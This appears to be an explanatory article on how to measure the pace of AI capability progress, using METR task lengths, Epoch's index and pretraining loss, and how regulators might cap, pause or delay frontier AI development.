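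The evaluator METR measures AI agents by the length of the tasks they complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the number of hours a skilled person would need. Suppose a company releases four models, six months apart, that manage tasks of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours. The table also lists the number of doublings from one hour, which is the base-2 logarithm of the length in hours. The last column gives scores on an invented benchmark, where a model that manages tasks of t hours scores t/(t + 1).

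| Model | Task length (gain) | Doublings (gain) | Benchmark score (gain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 hour | 0 | 50% |
| Second | 2 hours (+1) | 1 (+1) | 67% (+17) |
| Third | 4 hours (+2) | 2 (+1) | 80% (+13) |
| Fourth | 8 hours (+4) | 3 (+1) | 89% (+9) |

Progress across the four models is accelerating if measured in hours, steady if measured in doublings and slowing if measured by benchmark score. Limiting each release to a gain of two hours would block the fourth model, while limiting it to one doubling would allow all four. In METR's data on real models, task length has doubled every 129 days since 2023, according to the website Globaia. That is a constant 2.8 doublings a year, but the yearly gain in hours keeps growing, with task length going from 1 hour to 7 in one year and from 7 to 50 in the next.

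With several abilities, the speed also depends on the weights. Here are four more invented models:

| Model | Programming (gain) | Mathematics (gain) | Average (gain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Second | 45 (+5) | 60 (+20) | 52.5 (+12.5) |
| Third | 55 (+10) | 75 (+15) | 65 (+12.5) |
| Fourth | 70 (+15) | 85 (+10) | 77.5 (+12.5) |

Each model dominates the one before it, so the four rank in the same order under every weighting, but whether progress is speeding up still depends on the weights. Progress is steady at equal weights, accelerates if programming gets more than half the weight, and slows if it gets less.

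### Fourteen points a year

The best-known measure of how fast capabilities are growing is the trend in Epoch's index, where the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only after 18 months. If the trend continued, the highest score would rise another 21 points in that time, slightly more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

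Over periods of about a year, the trend is remarkably steady. On Epoch AI's figures, the record rose at 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and at 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. From one record to the next, it is much less regular:

| New record | Previous record | Days between releases | Gain in points | Gain at a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | GPT-5 | 61 | 0.3 | 2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro | 49 | 3.2 | 24 |
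| Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 47 | 0.8 | 6 |

GPT-5.5 Pro's 90% interval runs from 159 to 165, so measurement error alone could produce swings like these. A limit on the index's growth could work over a year, but a regulator that checked it every two months would mostly be responding to noise.

A limit also needs a starting point. Meta's best model scored 133 in April 2025, and its Muse Spark scored 152.6 a year later, a gain of 19.5 points. The record was then 158.6, set a month earlier by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 15.9 points higher than OpenAI's best model of March 2025. A rule that let each company gain at most 18 points a year over its own earlier models would have blocked Muse Spark but allowed GPT-5.4 Pro, the more capable model. Measuring every company against the industry record avoids this, but then the limit only affects companies near the record.

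Measuring acceleration also requires choosing the date when the pace changed. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found a linear increase in capabilities, but proposed using the same method to detect a sudden speed-up, such as one caused by AI systems doing AI research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* later found that the index's growth rate had increased by 90% in April 2024, and that growth on METR's task-length measure had increased by 40% that October. The estimated size and date of the speed-up therefore depend on the measure. The index also leaves out unreleased models, which matter most if the concern is AI improving itself inside a company.

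### Measurements from inside the companies

Anthropic used an index similar to Epoch's to check whether capability growth was accelerating when it assessed its model Claude Mythos Preview. A company can include its unreleased models in such an index. But a steeper rise in the index does not show whether AI caused the acceleration, because more computing power or a new training method could have the same effect.

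METR gathered more direct evidence inside Anthropic from August to October 2026, using internal data, benchmark scores for unreleased models and staff interviews. Globaia summarises the result as about twice the pace of progress on well-specified tasks. This restriction matters because models could improve quickly at tasks with a clear right answer but slowly at choosing which problems to work on.

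OpenAI has published a different kind of measurement, *pretraining loss*. Before a model learns to follow instructions, it learns to predict text one piece at a time. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the piece that came next. A model that always gave the right piece a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. *Perplexity* is e raised to the loss, so this model's perplexity would be 2. According to Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have also written about sharing the perplexity of each model.

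In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR calculated that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power and data, would suggest a slowdown.

Loss has a precise definition, but whether progress looks steady still depends on the unit. Suppose loss falls from 1.0 to 0.9 and then to 0.8, and no model could get below 0.6. The decline is steady in loss but slows in perplexity, which falls by 0.26 and then 0.23. As a share of the loss that a better model could still remove, the decline speeds up, from 25% to 33%. It is much harder to attribute a sevenfold increase in the rate at which loss falls to the choice of unit. For the rate to look constant in perplexity, perplexity would have to be about seven times lower in the later period than in the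 earlier one.

The measure leaves out everything that happens after pretraining, including the training that teaches models to reason and use tools. A limit on loss would therefore allow a company to make its models much more capable through later training. OpenAI also measured the loss on its own code, so the result may not apply to other kinds of text.

### Does capability have a good y-axis?

An argument made in 2026 is that none of these measures can show how fast AI capability itself is growing, because capability has no good vertical axis, one on which each step represents the same amount of improvement. To get one, researchers would have to establish exactly how a test score relates to the ability it measures, and exactly how that ability relates to the capability people care about. A loose relationship is enough to rank systems, since a system that does better on a mathematics test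 is probably better at mathematics, but it is not enough to show that one system is twice as far ahead as another.

The distances on Epoch's index, for example, depend on the curve shape Epoch AI assumes for every benchmark. Researchers also design new benchmarks to separate the models available at the time, so the trend partly reflects their choices. Agreement between two measures is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, since both could share the same bias.

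This argument is convincing against statements that don't name a measure, such as "AI improved twice as much this year as last year". It is weaker against a limit on capability growth, because a rule can rely on a fixed convention. Some noise rules limit how many decibels a source may add to the background level, although equal increases in decibels don't necessarily do equal harm. Developers could likewise know in advance that a gain of 14 points on a named version of an index is allowed and 15 is not.

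The convention has to stay fixed, though. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 166 to 169 after its release, which would have used up three points of a yearly allowance without any change in the model. Epoch has also changed the whole scale; on the original scale, the record rose by about 0.6 units a year. A regulator could keep one version of the index for several years, then link it to the next by running the same models on the old and new benchmarks. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also recommends including private benchmarks, which are harder for companies to game.

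A convention for scoring capability can be fixed and still be a bad basis for a limit. If a ten-point increase makes little difference to biological risk at one level and a large difference at another, the same limit will be too strict at the first level and too loose at the second. The regulator would need evidence about what changes over each part of the scale, such as how long evaluators need to understand the new models.

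### Limits that need less measurement

A rule could instead cap the gain in each listed ability, which requires no weights. In the programming and mathematics example, the second model would exceed a cap of 15 points per release because its mathematics score rose by 20, although its average rose by only 12.5. A weighted average can never rise by more than the largest single gain, so a cap on every ability is at least as strict as the same cap on the average.

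The rule still depends on what a point means on each test. The record on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3 went from 30% in July to 99.9% in September, which would break almost any cap. But a model that scores 90% on a test can never gain more than ten points, so the regulator would have to replace tests before models reached the maximum score. The cap should also apply to gains over a period of time, since a developer could otherwise split one large gain among several releases.

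A pause at fixed scores needs even less, because it uses only the order of the scores, as the poverty cutoffs do. The regulator could set steps at 50, 65 and 80 on both tests, and require a three-month pause whenever a developer's model reaches a new step on either test. All three later models in the example would trigger a pause. If a step counted only when a model had reached it on both tests, the second model would not.

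The spacing of the steps partly serves as a unit, because closer steps mean slower permitted progress. But the regulator can place the steps where new dangers begin, which is easier to defend than claiming that every point represents an equal gain in capability. A pause also comes too late to prevent a jump from 40 to 85 in one release. Lengthening the pause for each step crossed would give evaluators more time after such a jump.

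### Waiting periods

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive called for slower progress. The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposes a law with separate principles for pacing the frontier and for limiting how fast AI improves itself. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" before using it for research on making future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland and colleagues suggest perhaps nine months.

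The table shows how many times a year a new model could help build its successor, ignoring training time. The last column gives the progress expected during each wait if Epoch's index continues its recent trend.

| Wait | Possible rounds a year | Progress during the wait |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 | 0.5 points |
| 60 to 90 days | 4 to 6 | 2.3 to 3.5 points |
| 9 months | about 1 | 10.5 points |

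A waiting period limits how often AI can improve AI, but not how much it improves each time. Its advantage is that it requires measuring time instead of capability. Anthropic's version still requires deciding which models advance the frontier, which is hard when each model is better than the others on some dimensions. Since 14 days is a short delay, Anthropic could apply the wait to every new model unless an older one is at least as good on every dimension. The proposal from Lifland and colleagues doesn't require even that comparison because it depends only on when a model finished training.

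Altman and Brockman propose limiting how capable AI systems become instead of how fast they improve. Reece quotes their call for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", which could loosen as safety methods improve. A regulator would not need to measure the pace of improvement to apply such a limit, but would have to choose which people and which abilities to use for the comparison.

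### Limiting computing power or risk

The SAFE AI Act's provision also allows limits on inputs such as computing power, which has a natural unit. Lifland and colleagues suggest requiring companies to use, for example, at least 70% of their computing power to run models for outside users and at least 25% for safety work whose code and results they publish, leaving at most 5% for everything else. Auditors could check those shares without deciding which model is more capable.

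Limits on computing power for training become less effective as computing power becomes more productive. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that each year developers need about a sixth as much of it to reach the same capability. A company that cut its training computing power to a sixth could therefore make up the loss in about a year if efficiency kept improving at that rate, though having less computing power for experiments would probably slow the improvement. Lifland and colleagues would use a measure such as Epoch's index to adjust the required shares. An error in the index would make the limits somewhat too tight or too loose, but it would not by itself determine whether a company may release a model.

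The system Lifland and colleagues prefer would eventually limit risk directly, for example to less than 1% existential risk a month. Probability has a true zero and a fixed unit, so we can calculate that a 1% risk every month compounds to about 11% over a year. The risk estimates themselves would be far less certain than this arithmetic. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that risk assessment is subjective, which makes this system more vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government than their simpler proposals.
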